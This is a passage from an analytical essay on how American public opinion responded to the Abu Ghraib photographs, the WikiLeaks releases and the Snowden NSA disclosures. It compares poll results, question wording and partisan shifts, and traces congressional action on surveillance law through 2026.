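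Pew's figures for 2004 fit this pattern. The share of people who believed the war was going well fell by 9 points and then rose by 11, while the share who thought it was the right decision moved by 3 and then 4. The two measures also diverged in 2008, when support for the decision kept falling even though many more people than a year earlier thought the military effort was going well. *Reality Asserts Itself* (Baum and Groeling, 2010) argues that political leaders' rhetoric and events on the ground both shape opinion of a war, and that the influence of each changes as the war goes on.

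So there is no good reason to attribute any of the decline after the summer of 2004 to the photographs. Some people may have remembered the pictures and turned against the war a year later, but polls that survey a new sample each time can't detect such delayed effects. The polls do rule out a large, immediate and lasting loss of support.

### Whom people blamed

Opinion of the government's conduct in the scandal shifted more than opinion of the war. In an ABC News/Washington Post poll of 5–6 May, 48% approved of Bush's handling of the abuse and 35% disapproved. By 20–23 May, 36% approved and 57% disapproved. Some of the new critics had expressed no opinion at first, a group that shrank from 17% to 7%.

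Most people did not think the guards had acted alone, but they didn't agree on how high the responsibility went:

- *Newsweek*, 13–14 May (1,010 adults): 45% thought that superiors had authorised the abuse, and 36% that low-ranking soldiers had acted on their own.
- ABC News/Washington Post, 20–23 May (1,005 adults): 54% thought the soldiers were following orders, and 40% that they were acting on their own. Yet 60% thought the abuse was a matter of a few isolated incidents.
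- NBC News/Wall Street Journal, 25–28 June (1,025 registered voters): 36% traced the decision no higher than the guards and their immediate superiors, 20% to military leaders in Iraq, and 35% to leaders in Washington.

Despite this suspicion, 57% of people in the *Newsweek* poll wanted Donald Rumsfeld to stay on as defence secretary and 30% wanted him out. People also got tired of the story quickly. In CBS News polls, the share who thought the media had spent too much time on it rose from 49% on 11 May to 61% on 20–23 May. Over the same period, the share who believed the Pentagon had tried to cover up the abuse rose from 43% to 51%.

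In July the Program on International Policy Attitudes (PIPA), which studies American opinion on foreign policy, surveyed 892 adults from a randomly recruited online panel. PIPA's *U.S. Public Rejects Nearly All Forms of Torture or Coercion* (2004) reports that 51% thought Justice Department memos on the laws against torture had set a tone that contributed to the abuse at Abu Ghraib, while 37% accepted the administration's position that they had not. 71% wanted officials who engage in torture or order it to be tried and punished, but only 35% thought Rumsfeld should leave office, about the same as in May.

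PIPA explained that the damage to the administration was modest because many people did not know the facts. Rumsfeld had approved several of the harsh methods that interrogators used at the prison, but only 35% of respondents knew he had approved making detainees go naked, and 45% knew he had approved using dogs to threaten them. Of those who knew he had approved all the methods PIPA asked about, 60% wanted him removed, compared with 26% of those who thought he had approved none.

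The difference is large, but it doesn't show that better information would have made Rumsfeld lose his job. Pew had found the month before that people who already opposed the administration were more likely to follow the scandal, and so they were more likely to learn who had approved what. Some of Rumsfeld's critics may also have guessed that he had approved everything. Only an experiment that gave the facts to people chosen at random could establish whether knowing them changed people's views.

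### Whether torture can be justified

Two polls from that summer seem to disagree about torture. PIPA asked whether the United States should abide by the international rule that "governments should never use physical torture". 66% agreed, and 29% called the rule too restrictive. Even when a detainee might be withholding information that could stop an attack, majorities rejected threatening him with dogs (58%), making him go naked (75%) and holding his head under water (81%). Opposition fell when PIPA asked people to suppose that the government was highly confident the detainee had such information. Small majorities then accepted hooding (56%), loud noise (56%) and stress positions (52%).

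Pew asked instead whether torture could be justified, and 43% said it sometimes could, according to an August 2004 newspaper report reprinted in Peterson's *The Crap That Fills Americans' Minds*. That is 14 points more than the share who told PIPA that a total ban was too strict. The wording is the most likely reason. PIPA's question mentions international law and prompts people to endorse a principle, while a question about whether torture can "sometimes" be justified prompts them to think of an exception.

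Opinion about torture barely changed after the Abu Ghraib scandal, according to the best record of it, a series of Pew Research Center surveys. Pew's *Terrorism Worries Little Changed; Most Give Government Good Marks for Reducing Threat* (2015) reported that views on whether torturing suspected terrorists could be justified had changed little over the previous decade. It was published that January, a month after the Senate Intelligence Committee released the summary of its report on the CIA's interrogations, an official disclosure that gave far more detail than the Abu Ghraib photographs but had no pictures.

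The series begins after the photographs came out, so it can't show how they affected opinion. Views on torture may have shifted in May 2004 and then settled before Pew first asked. Responses also differ sharply by party, so a stable total could hide opposite shifts among Republicans and Democrats.

### Verdicts on the WikiLeaks releases

With WikiLeaks, pollsters also asked whether publishing the documents was right. Polls in the week after the Afghan war logs came out gave widely different results. Pew Research Center asked people who had heard of the leak whether it served or harmed the public interest, and they split almost evenly. Gallup's *In U.S., New High of 43% Call Afghanistan War a "Mistake"* reports that two-thirds of all adults thought it wrong to publish the files. Rasmussen Reports asked likely voters about "secret government documents" that media outlets release, and offered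 "hurting national security" as one of the answers (*Toplines*, 2010). In December, after the diplomatic cables came out, responses to Pew's question were much more negative. Responses to an ABC News/Washington Post poll the following week, described in Langer Research Associates' *WikiLeaks* (2010), were more negative still.

| Pollster and dates (2010) | Who answered | Favourable | Unfavourable |
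|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 27 July–1 August | All adults | 25% (right to publish) | 66% (wrong) |
| Pew Research Center, 29 July–1 August | Those who had heard of the leak | 42% (serves public interest) | 47% (harms it) |
| Rasmussen Reports, 30–31 July | Likely voters | 19% (public service) | 67% (hurts national security) |
| Pew Research Center, 2–5 December | Those following the story | 31% (serves public interest) | 60% (harms it) |
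| Langer Research Associates, 9–12 December | All adults | 20% (serves public interest) | 68% (harms it) |

Only the two Pew figures are comparable, because Pew asked nearly the same question of nearly the same kind of people. The share who saw harm rose by 13 points, more than the roughly 7 needed for a statistically significant change between subgroups of this size.

Langer Research Associates, which produced the ABC poll, found a steeper fall, from 42–47 in August to 29–53 and then 20–68 within a week in December. The size of the fall is uncertain because the first pair leaves out people who had heard nothing of the leak and the last comes from a different pollster. Langer suggested that Julian Assange's legal troubles had hurt his cause. London police arrested him at Sweden's request on 7 December, between the two December polls, which may explain some of the movement that week. The arrest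 can't explain Pew's 60%, because Pew had already finished interviewing, although the Swedish allegations were public by then.

The leaked material had also changed. Many Americans already doubted the war in Afghanistan and may have thought the public had a right to reports from it, while fewer people may have seen any wrongdoing to expose in diplomats' private messages. Republicans moved much further than Democrats, which suggests that politics played a part. None of these polls asked people for their reasons, so these explanations are guesses.

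People judged the newspapers less harshly than WikiLeaks. In December, 38% of those following the story thought news organisations had gone too far in reporting the cables, 39% thought they had struck the right balance, and 14% thought they had held back too much. In a poll by ABC News and the *Washington Post*, 59% of all adults said the government should try to arrest Assange and charge him.

In August Pew had described the people most attentive to the war logs as more critical of the leak. Of those who had heard a lot about it, 53% thought it harmed the public interest, compared with 40% of those who had heard a little. The fuller table in Pew Research Center (2010) shows that 42% of both groups thought the leak served the public interest, while 5% of those who had heard a lot gave no clear verdict, compared with 18% of those who had heard a little. People who had heard more were therefore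 more likely to have an opinion, and the additional opinions were all critical.

One plausible reason is that people who followed the story also heard more from the officials who condemned the leak. Age may also explain part of the gap. Older people tend to hear more news, and those aged 50 and over thought the leak harmful by 55% to 34%, while those under 50 thought it useful by 48% to 40%. Gallup's poll from the same week is evidence against a strong effect of exposure, because people gave about the same answer whether they paid a lot of attention to the story or only a little.

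### Afghanistan in August 2010

Gallup also measured support for the war in its poll of 1,208 adults, which ran from 27 July, two days after the release, to 1 August. In that poll, 43% said it had been a mistake to send troops to Afghanistan, the highest share since the war began. Gallup's *Americans Behind Petraeus; See Tough Job in Afghanistan* (2010) reported 38% from a poll of 8–11 July. The polls had margins of error of 3 and 4 points, so a difference of 5 points is needed to show a change, and the rise was exactly 5. Approval of Obama's handling of the war was 36%, down from 48% in February.

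Newspapers linked the fall in support to the leak. An AFP report in The Express Tribune, *Faith in Obama's handling of Afghan war at record low* (2010), opened by saying that support had hit an all-time low after the leak. Gallup was more careful, pointing out that nearly six months separated its readings of Obama's approval on Afghanistan and that Americans' pessimism about progress in the war had not changed since early July.

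Rising deaths make the leak's effect very hard to isolate. *Public Support for War/Obama Plummets*, a blog post by Brinkmann that relays figures from *USA Today*, puts American deaths in Afghanistan at 60 in June and 66 in July, each a record at the time. The period between Gallup's two polls therefore included both the leak and most of July, the deadliest month of the war up to then. Both would likely push opinion the same way, and no other poll was taken between the deaths and the leak to separate their effects.

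Support for the war in Afghanistan was also falling before the WikiLeaks release. ABC News' *Obama Loses Ground on Afghanistan As the War's Intensity Mounts* (2010) reports that 43% thought the war worth fighting in a mid-July poll, down from 52% in December. Approval of Obama's handling of the war had dropped from 56% in April to 45%. These declines make it plausible that support would have kept falling without the leak.

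The leak also had a small audience. Gallup found 16% following news about the documents very closely and 37% somewhat closely. If only these people reacted to the files, about 9% of them (5 out of 53) would have had to decide that the war was a mistake to produce the whole 5-point rise. That is possible, but two-thirds of them thought WikiLeaks was wrong to publish the files.

The dip did not last in Gallup's polls. *Americans Less Pessimistic About U.S. Progress in Afghanistan* (Gallup, 2010) found that by 19–21 November, 58% said sending troops had not been a mistake, up from 52% after the leak and the same as in early July. Approval of Obama's handling of the war had returned to 44%. Gallup thought news of recent military successes might explain the recovery. The recovery also suggests that deaths alone did not cause the dip, because 2010 was the deadliest year of the war, with nearly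 500 Americans killed compared with 317 in 2009. ABC News (2010) found no such recovery at the end of the year. The public's view of the war was still getting worse, but approval of Obama's handling of it was 45%, no different from mid-July, so the ABC polls show little sign that the leak had an effect.

### What officials did, and when

Officials responded fastest to the Abu Ghraib photographs while they were in the news. Within about a week of the broadcast, Bush went on Arabic television and promised to bring the soldiers responsible to justice, VOA reported. In late June the White House released hundreds of pages of internal documents and formally disowned a 2002 Justice Department memo that seemed to condone torture (Cornwell, 2004, *Bush's re-election hopes slide as Iraq prisoner abuse scandal deepens*). By then most Americans disapproved of Bush's handling of the abuse, and he was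 running for re-election, so he had an obvious political motive.

The law took much longer to change. Bush signed the Detainee Treatment Act on 30 December 2005, 20 months after the broadcast. The act banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of people in American custody and required military interrogators to follow the Army field manual. Senator John McCain, who had been a prisoner of war in Vietnam, wrote the ban, and the Senate backed it by 90 votes to 9 in October despite White House objections.

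The law was in line with what most people had told PIPA the year before, but polls suggest there was little public pressure for it at the time. In June 2005, Pew found that 54% of Americans thought the reported mistreatment of prisoners at Guantanamo Bay, the American detention camp in Cuba, consisted of isolated incidents, while 34% thought it was part of a wider pattern. More people thought the press was giving the subject too much attention (39%) than the right amount (32%). A new leak may have mattered more than public pressure. In November, while Congress and the White House were still arguing over the ban, the *Washington Post* revealed that the CIA was holding prisoners in secret jails abroad.

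After the WikiLeaks releases, officials kept the war policy and acted to prevent further leaks. In the week the Afghan logs came out, Congress approved Obama's request for more war funding, though by a narrower margin than the year before. That autumn the administration shifted its emphasis from July 2011, when the withdrawal was to begin, to the end of 2014, when combat troops were to be out. In Gallup's November poll, 38% wanted a faster exit and 40% wanted no timetable at all, so the public did not clearly favour either course. In October 2011 Obama ordered agencies to tighten the security of their classified networks and set up programmes to detect employees who might leak.

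The public did get some of the prosecutions it favoured. A court-martial sentenced Manning to 35 years in prison in 2013, and Obama cut the sentence short in 2017. In December 2010, when 59% of Americans wanted Assange charged, his lawyer said a grand jury in Virginia was already considering the case. The Justice Department made its first charges against him public in April 2019.

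## Opinion about surveillance after the Snowden disclosures

Opinion of the NSA's surveillance barely moved in the weeks after Snowden's first disclosures, turned against the agency by January 2014, and swung back towards security by the end of 2015. This was slower than the change after Abu Ghraib and the Afghan war logs, when opinion of each war worsened in the next poll and then recovered. Congress rejected a limit on the surveillance in July 2013, when the public was unusually worried about civil liberties. It passed one in June 2015, when more people wanted stronger protection against terrorism.

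### When approval fell

Pew Research Center first asked about "the government's collection of telephone and internet data" on 12–16 June 2013, when 48% of 1,512 adults approved and 47% disapproved. After five more weeks of headlines, a July poll with a sample of about 1,500 found 50% approving and 44% disapproving, a change from June small enough to be chance. Approval then fell 10 points in six months, and by 15–19 January 2014, 40% of 1,504 adults approved and 53% disapproved. The programme had been secret until June, so there is no earlier reading, and the first stories may have changed some minds before Pew started asking.

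Polls by Quinnipiac University and CBS News help to date the fall. Quinnipiac asked registered voters whether anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties or not far enough to protect the country. The share answering "too far" hardly changed between July 2013 (46%) and late September (43%), then reached 51% on 4–7 January 2014, according to the poll archive PollingReport. When Pew asked adults much the same question in the first week of November, 44% said "too far", so the change on this question probably came in the last two months of 2013. CBS News, which also offered the answer that the balance was about right, found that the share saying "too far" rose from 36% in June to 43% in mid-November, but it had no readings in between.

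Several events around then could have changed minds. At the end of October the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA was tapping the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres. In December a federal judge ruled that the collection of phone records was probably unconstitutional, and a review group appointed by Obama concluded that the records had not been essential to preventing attacks. Many people had approved of the programme because they believed it worked. In June, 53% thought it had helped prevent terrorist attacks. In November, 39% thought the surveillance programmes had made the country safer, 38% saw no difference and 14% thought they had made it less safe, according to Pew Research Center's *Section 4* (2013). The June and November questions were different, so the figures don't measure a fall in that belief. Pew also surveyed members of the Council on Foreign Relations, an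 association of foreign-policy specialists, and 68% thought the programmes had made the country safer.

Obama's falling popularity is the main rival explanation. His approval declined steadily from May to November, then recovered a little in December. If opinion of the NSA had followed opinion of the president, worry about civil liberties should have eased in December too, but Quinnipiac's January poll showed the opposite. This evidence is weak because it rests on a small recovery and two pollsters, but it makes it unlikely that the president's ratings were the only cause.

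Approval fell most among black and Hispanic people. In June, 60% of each group approved of the programme, compared with 44% of white people. By January approval was 43% among black people, 40% among Hispanic people and 39% among white people. Pew gives the sizes of these groups only on request, but if each poll had about 150 black and 150 Hispanic respondents, chance would not normally produce a fall of more than about 13 points, and approval in these groups fell by 17 and 20 points. The 5-point fall among white people is at the edge of what chance could produce. Black and Hispanic people made up roughly a quarter of American adults, so by a rough calculation they account for more than half of the overall 8-point fall.

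Pew did not explain why. The high approval in June was probably not due to ignorance of the programme's reach, because 66% of black respondents already thought the government had probably collected their own data, compared with 51% of white respondents. Black respondents were no more likely than white respondents to say this would violate their privacy. Black voters had heavily supported Obama in 2012, and some may have trusted the programme because they trusted him. Testing that would require his approval ratings by race over the same months.

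### Civil liberties or protection

The question about civil liberties and protection is older than the question about approval. Pew has asked it since 2004, and Quinnipiac used almost the same wording. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is the share who thought anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties, and the second is the share who thought they had not gone far enough to protect the country.

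| Date | Pew (adults) | Quinnipiac (registered voters) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | 27%–58% | 25%–63% |
| July 2013 | 47%–35% | 46%–39% |
| Autumn 2013 | 44%–39% (30 October–6 November) | 43%–40% (23–29 September) |
| January 2014 | – | 51%–33% |
| September 2014 | 35%–50% | – |
| Late 2015 | 28%–56% (8–13 December) | 27%–61% (23–30 November) |
| June 2016 | – | 26%–62% |
| September 2016 | – | 32%–53% (likely voters) |
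| February 2017 | – | 52%–38% |

Wherever both pollsters asked at about the same time, their figures are within 5 points of each other, so the large swings are unlikely to be one firm's error. Worry about civil liberties was about 20 points higher in July 2013 than in January 2010. Some of that gap may not be due to Snowden, because the 2010 polls came a few weeks after a man tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit on Christmas Day. Fear of terrorism was probably higher than usual then.

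By September 2014 the balance of opinion had reversed. The Hill's *Poll* reports a Pew survey of 2,002 adults, with a margin of error of 2.5 points, in which 50% thought policies had not gone far enough and 35% thought they had gone too far. In the same survey, 62% were very concerned about Islamic extremism. The Islamic State (ISIS) had captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June, and by early September it had released videos of the killing of two American journalists.

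Most of the reversal happened before the attacks in Paris on 13 November 2015 and in San Bernardino, California, on 2 December, which are often given as the reason for it. Between July 2013 and December 2015, the share who thought policies had not gone far enough rose from 35% to 56%. Of those 21 points, 15 had come by September 2014, more than a year before Paris. The share was 49% in January 2015, so the attacks can account for about 7 points. Pew Research Center's *Views of Government's Handling of Terrorism Fall to Post-9/11 Low* (2015), a survey of 1,500 adults, shows larger effects on other questions. The share naming terrorism, national security or ISIS as the country's most important problem rose from 4% to 29% in a year, and the share who thought the government was doing well at reducing the threat fell from 72% to 46%.

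People had probably not stopped caring about surveillance. When CBS News asked how concerned they were about losing some of their privacy because of steps the government took to fight terrorism, 28% were very concerned in June 2013, 27% in November 2015 and 28% in March 2016. Yet over roughly the same period, the share telling CBS that the government had gone too far in infringing on privacy rose from 36% to 45%, then fell to 26%.

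The two results are compatible because a question that makes people choose between two worries measures only which one is greater. Someone as concerned about privacy in 2015 as in 2013 could give a different answer if they had become more afraid of terrorism. But concern could also have risen and fallen again without these polls showing it, because CBS's first poll came four days after the *Guardian*'s first story and PollingReport lists no more until 2015.

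Public attitudes to security were tested directly in early 2016, when a court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone that one of the San Bernardino attackers had used. Pew surveyed 1,002 adults and found 51% in favour of Apple unlocking it and 38% against.

The effect of an attack on opinion may also wear off. NBC News and the *Wall Street Journal* asked whether people worried more that the government would not go far enough in monitoring potential terrorists or that it would violate average citizens' privacy. The share more worried about too little monitoring was 55% in December 2015, just after the San Bernardino attack, 47% in March 2016, and 54% in June, a week after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. The December poll covered all adults and the later ones only registered voters, so the fall to March is less certain than the rise to June.

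Then, in February 2017, 52% of registered voters told Quinnipiac that anti-terrorism policies had gone too far, as many as after Snowden. There had been no disclosure on Snowden's scale in between. Donald Trump had become president in January and immediately barred citizens of seven mostly Muslim countries from entering the United States, saying this would prevent terrorism. People who disliked that order could have answered "too far" without thinking about the NSA. The 2013 results are easier to connect with surveillance, because it was the anti-terrorism policy in the news, but they too measure a general mood.

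A March 2018 Monmouth University poll of 803 adults found that 82% thought the government monitored or spied on American citizens, and 53% were very or somewhat worried about it invading their own privacy. When asked whether such spying was justified, 18% said usually, 53% sometimes and 26% rarely.

### Views of the leak and of Snowden

In June 2013, 49% of adults thought the leak served the public interest and 44% thought it harmed the public interest. Even so, 54% wanted the government to pursue a criminal case against the person responsible, while 38% did not. Opinion of the diplomatic cables leak had been much less favorable in December 2010, when 29% thought it served the public interest and 53% thought it was harmful. Gallup and other pollsters asked about Snowden in the same weeks of June 2013 and got varying results.

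Opinion had hardly changed by January 2014, when 45% said the leak served the public interest and 43% said it harmed it. A majority (56%) favoured prosecuting Snowden, while 32% were opposed. Respondents to the November 2013 survey, which asked different questions beforehand, were much more hostile to the leak, with 55% saying it did harm. Members of the Council on Foreign Relations were more hostile still, with 69% seeing harm and 28% seeing benefit.

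People's views of the NSA's data collection only partly explain whether they wanted Snowden prosecuted. Among those who approved of the programme in January, 70% wanted him prosecuted. Those who disapproved were almost evenly divided, with 45% for prosecution and 43% against.

Age made a difference too.

| June 2013 | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak served the public interest | 60% | 51% | 46% | 36% |
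| Leak harmed it | 34% | 43% | 47% | 53% |
| Prosecute the leaker | 44% | 53% | 63% | 55% |
| Do not prosecute | 50% | 39% | 31% | 33% |
| Approve of the data collection | 43% | 50% | 52% | 45% |

Most people aged 65 and over thought the leak harmful, though they were about as likely as those under 30 to approve of the data collection. Support for surveillance therefore does not explain their view of the leak, and they may have objected to the breach of secrecy itself. The age gap remained in January, when people under 30 saw benefit rather than harm by 57% to 35%, while those aged 50 and over saw harm by 49% to 37%. People under 30 were evenly split on prosecuting Snowden, with 42% in favor and 42% against.

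These polls all date from the first seven months after the disclosures. Snowden has since spent more than a decade in Russia, so they may be a poor guide to how Americans see him now. They do show that divided public opinion about the leak gave officials no reason to drop the charges.

### What Congress did, and when

The programmes Snowden exposed operated under two laws. The NSA collected phone records in bulk under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 2001. PRISM operated under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets agencies require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. The agencies also collect Americans' messages to those foreigners, and the FBI can search for them. Both laws would expire on fixed dates unless Congress renewed them.

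Pew's question about "telephone and internet data" covered both programmes, so its results can't show how much of the fall in approval was due to each. None of the long-running questions named Section 702.

| Date | What happened | Nearest reading ("too far"–"not far enough") |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2013 | House rejects a limit on phone records, 205–217 | 47%–35%, July 2013 |
| 17 January 2014 | Obama proposes changes to the NSA's collection | 51%–33%, January 2014 |
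| 18 November 2014 | Senate blocks the USA FREEDOM Act, 58–42 | 35%–50%, September 2014 |
| 2 June 2015 | Obama signs the USA FREEDOM Act | 49% "not far enough", January 2015 |
| 19 January 2018 | Trump signs a six-year renewal of Section 702 | 52%–38%, February 2017 |
| 20 April 2024 | Joe Biden signs a two-year renewal | – |
| 12 June 2026 | Section 702 lapses | – |

Congress did not pass limits on surveillance while the public was most concerned. It came closest in July 2013, when Justin Amash, a Republican, and John Conyers, a Democrat, proposed to stop the NSA collecting the phone records of people who were not under investigation. Their proposal lost by 12 votes. Members could have found support for either side in that month's polls. More people worried about civil liberties than about protecting the country, but half the public approved of the programme.

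Obama gave his speech when opposition was at or near its height. He ordered the NSA to get a court's approval before searching the phone records and asked for a new arrangement under which the government would no longer hold them, but only Congress could end bulk collection for good. Most people who had heard of his proposals thought they would make no real difference to people's privacy, including 86% of Republicans, 78% of independents and 56% of Democrats. Among everyone who had heard of them, 79% also thought they would make little difference to fighting terrorism. Obama could therefore claim that the changes carried little risk, but there was little public demand for them.

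The USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, was introduced in October 2013. The House passed a version in May 2014. In the Senate that November, it fell two votes short of the 60 it needed, after Republican leaders argued that it would weaken the country against ISIS. It passed the next year because Section 215 was about to expire and a federal appeals court had ruled in May 2015 that the section had never authorised bulk collection. The act left the records with the phone companies and required the NSA to get a court order for specific searches. When the act passed, the public's main worry was terrorism.

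Public opinion may still have mattered. Members of Congress wrote the bill while opinion was turning against the NSA, and without that turn there might have been no bill ready when the deadline arrived. But the law, which passed 24 months after the first story, depended on an expiration date that Congress had set years before the leak. If Section 215 had been permanent, its opponents would have needed to win a Senate vote when the polls were against them.

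Quinnipiac's last poll before the 2018 renewal of Section 702 had civil liberties well ahead, but Congress renewed the law for six years anyway. The House rejected an amendment that would have required warrants for searching Americans' messages, and a similar amendment failed in 2024 on a 212–212 tie. Democrats helped defeat the 2024 amendment, according to Reason's *Trump Backs Section 702 Reauthorization After Once Calling To 'KILL FISA'* (2026), and Trump, then out of office, urged Republicans to kill the law. By March 2026 he was president again and wanted an 18-month extension without changes. Representative Jim Jordan, who had voted for the warrant amendment in 2024, agreed with him.

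The 2026 renewal still failed. *House approves short-term extension of key surveillance law* (Kim, 2026) reports that in April the House rejected a five-year deal, and 20 Republicans then helped block the 18-month extension. Congress passed a stopgap to the end of the month. On 29 April the House approved a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, with 42 Democrats in favour and 22 Republicans against, according to KIOS's *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear* (2026). The bill required FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans' information but did not require warrants. It also banned a government digital currency, a ban the Senate would not accept. Congress instead passed a 45-day extension, by 261 to 111 in the House, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026).

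In June the House rejected another short extension of Section 702 by 218 votes to 198, and the law lapsed the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Trump had made Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to him, acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats refused to extend the law while Pulte held the post. Republican objections to warrantless searches, a dispute over a digital currency and Pulte's unpopular appointment are enough to explain the lapse without a surge in public concern.

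The lapse has had little practical effect so far. Laperruque, who works for a group that campaigns for limits on surveillance, pointed out before the lapse in *Stop the FISA Fearmongering and Allow Fair Votes on Reforms* (2026) that the law keeps existing orders in force until they expire. The surveillance court had approved a year of collection in March. In November Jay Clayton, Pulte's successor, testified that the number of communications collected had not fallen substantially, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. He still wanted a quick renewal, in case internet companies began refusing to comply.

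Supporters of a warrant rule have some new evidence. The FBI searched Section 702 data for information about Americans 7,413 times in the year to November 2025, up from 5,518 the year before. The surveillance court's March ruling reportedly criticised search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals. By 27 October the administration was 44 days past the legal deadline for publishing the ruling. Two Democratic senators accused officials of hiding it until Congress had renewed the law.

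Privacy campaigners also claim the support of voters. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that campaigners accuse two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, of ignoring those voters by seeking a renewal before the new members arrive. But people vote in midterm elections for many reasons, so a change of majority is very weak evidence of what they think of Section 702. Himes has warned the administration that a renewal in early 2027 would be "a very different 702". Congress had still not restored the law by 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), and the court's orders run out on 17 March 2027.

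## How opinion divided by party

Large shifts in opinion within the parties may not show up in national totals. Between 2006 and 2013, Republicans' answers to one question about surveillance shifted by 40 points, while the national total shifted by 6.

Partisan sorting means opinions on an issue come to line up with party membership. Polarisation means opinions across the whole public move apart, so that fewer people hold views in the middle. Sorting can happen without polarisation. Suppose 25 of 50 Republicans and 25 of 50 Democrats support a programme. If every Republican comes to support it and every Democrat comes to oppose it, the programme still has 50 supporters, but anyone who knows a person's party now knows that person's opinion.

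Sorting sometimes happens because people follow a party cue, a signal from their party's leaders that they use to decide what they think. It can also happen without leaders, when people move to the party that shares their view or when Republicans and Democrats react differently to the same facts.

### Surveillance under Bush and under Obama

The NSA leaks of 2005–06 came under a Republican president, and Snowden's came under a Democrat. ABC News and the *Washington Post* polled in January 2006, after the first stories about warrantless monitoring, and Gallup and *USA Today* polled in May 2006, after the story about call records. Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-Terror Tactic* (2013) and its later reports that summer compared new results with these polls and a 2002 Pew poll.

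| Percentage who gave each answer | Date | Republicans | Democrats | Independents | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA monitoring then in the news is acceptable | January 2006 | 75 | 37 | 44 | 51 |
| | June 2013 | 52 | 64 | 53 | 56 |
| Would feel their privacy violated if the government had their data | May 2006 | 28 | 77 | 61 | 57 |
| | June 2013 | 68 | 53 | 69 | 63 |
| News media should report secret anti-terrorism methods | May 2006 | 26 | 59 | 53 | 47 |
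| | July 2013 | 43 | 45 | 51 | 47 |
| Government should be able to monitor everyone's email to prevent attacks | July 2002 | 53 | 41 | 45 | 45 |
| | June 2013 | 45 | 53 | 38 | 45 |

The parties changed places on the first two questions, but on all three they were much closer together after Snowden's leaks than after the leaks under Bush. The gap on whether the monitoring was acceptable shrank from 38 points to 12, the gap on privacy from 49 to 15, and the gap on whether the media should report secret methods from 33 to 2. The 12-point gap is only slightly larger than the difference of about 10 points that chance alone could produce between groups of the size Pew interviewed, 224 Republicans and 337 Democrats.

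Opponents of the president also paid more attention to the news. In June 2013, 32% of Republicans and people leaning Republican were following the phone records story very closely, compared with 24% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic. In 2004, Bush's critics had followed the Abu Ghraib story more closely.

### Why the totals hardly moved

If each party keeps the same share of the population, the change in the national total is each group's share multiplied by its change, added up. In Pew's surveys of 2006, Republicans averaged 27.8% of adults, Democrats 33.1% and independents 30.9%. For the question about privacy this gives:

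- Republicans: 0.278 × 40 = +11.1 points
- Democrats: 0.331 × (−24) = −7.9 points
- independents: 0.309 × 8 = +2.5 points

The contributions sum to +5.7 points, close to the actual rise of 6 points, from 57% to 63%. Using party shares from June 2013, when only 23% of adults called themselves Republicans, the Republican contribution is +9.2 points and the Democratic one is still −7.9. These two nearly cancel, and independents account for most of the remaining rise.

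On media reporting, the same sum gives +4.7 for Republicans, −4.6 for Democrats and −0.6 for independents. The total was 47% in both years.

Pew Research Center described overall public reactions to the two NSA stories as similar. The totals were similar, but the party makeup of the critics had changed. When the answers are weighted by party share, Democrats made up about 46% of those who found the monitoring unacceptable in January 2006, and Republicans about 15%. In June 2013 each party made up a little over a quarter of the critics, and independents made up the rest. A Democratic leader who ignored the critics in 2006 would have ignored most of the party. By 2013 the leaders of both parties could ignore them and still keep most of their own supporters.

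People changing parties can explain only a little of this. In 2006, Republicans who would have felt violated made up about 8% of all adults. If everyone who left the party by 2013 had been unconcerned about privacy, and nobody had joined, that group would have made up about 34% of the smaller party. The actual figure was 68%, so many Republicans must have changed their minds, unless a very large number of worried people joined.

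### What the wording can explain

The January 2006 question described the NSA investigating terrorism suspects by listening to calls and reading emails "without first getting court approval to do so". The 2013 question described the agency getting "secret court orders" to track the call records of millions of Americans. The mention of a court and the collection of records rather than conversations probably made the later programme sound more acceptable, but it covered millions of people rather than suspects. Someone with settled principles could have accepted one programme and rejected the other.

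The share of independents who found the monitoring acceptable rose by 9 points, which gives a rough idea of how much of the change had nothing to do with party. If the wording and other influences common to all groups added about 9 points, then the difference from that baseline was about 18 points upward for Democrats and 32 points downward for Republicans. The estimate is crude, since many independents lean towards a party and the wording may have affected each group differently.

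The other questions match more closely. The May 2006 privacy question asked about phone companies handing over customers' records, which the NSA was also getting in 2013, although the later question added internet activity. The questions on media reporting and email seem to have used the same wording both times, and the national result for each was the same in both years.

The reversal on email is the least certain. Pew Research Center put that question to only 165 Republicans in 2013, with a margin of error of 9.2 points, so their 8-point fall could be due to chance, though the Democrats' 12-point rise probably isn't. Even so, wording can't easily explain a 40-point rise among Republicans and a 24-point fall among Democrats on the same question.

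### Where the parties did not divide

Republicans and Democrats gave nearly the same answers about Snowden himself. In the survey of 12–16 June 2013, 59% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats wanted the government to prosecute the person responsible for the leak, compared with 48% of independents. The leak served the public interest according to 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats.

Gallup found more of a split a few days earlier. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans oppose, Democrats support NSA surveillance, poll says*, it interviewed 1,008 adults on the Monday and Tuesday of that week. Republicans thought Snowden had been right to leak the information by 49% to 38%, and Democrats thought he had been wrong by 49% to 39%. Gaps of 10 or 11 points are about as large as chance can produce in party groups from a sample of that size, and Gallup asked whether he had acted rightly,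 not whether the leak did any good. The parties differed more clearly on the programme, which 49% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans approved of. People in both parties supported the newspapers' decision to publish.

Opinion divided more sharply within the parties than between them. Pew Research Center separated Republicans who agreed with the Tea Party from other Republicans, and liberal Democrats from other Democrats, counting independents with the party they leaned towards.

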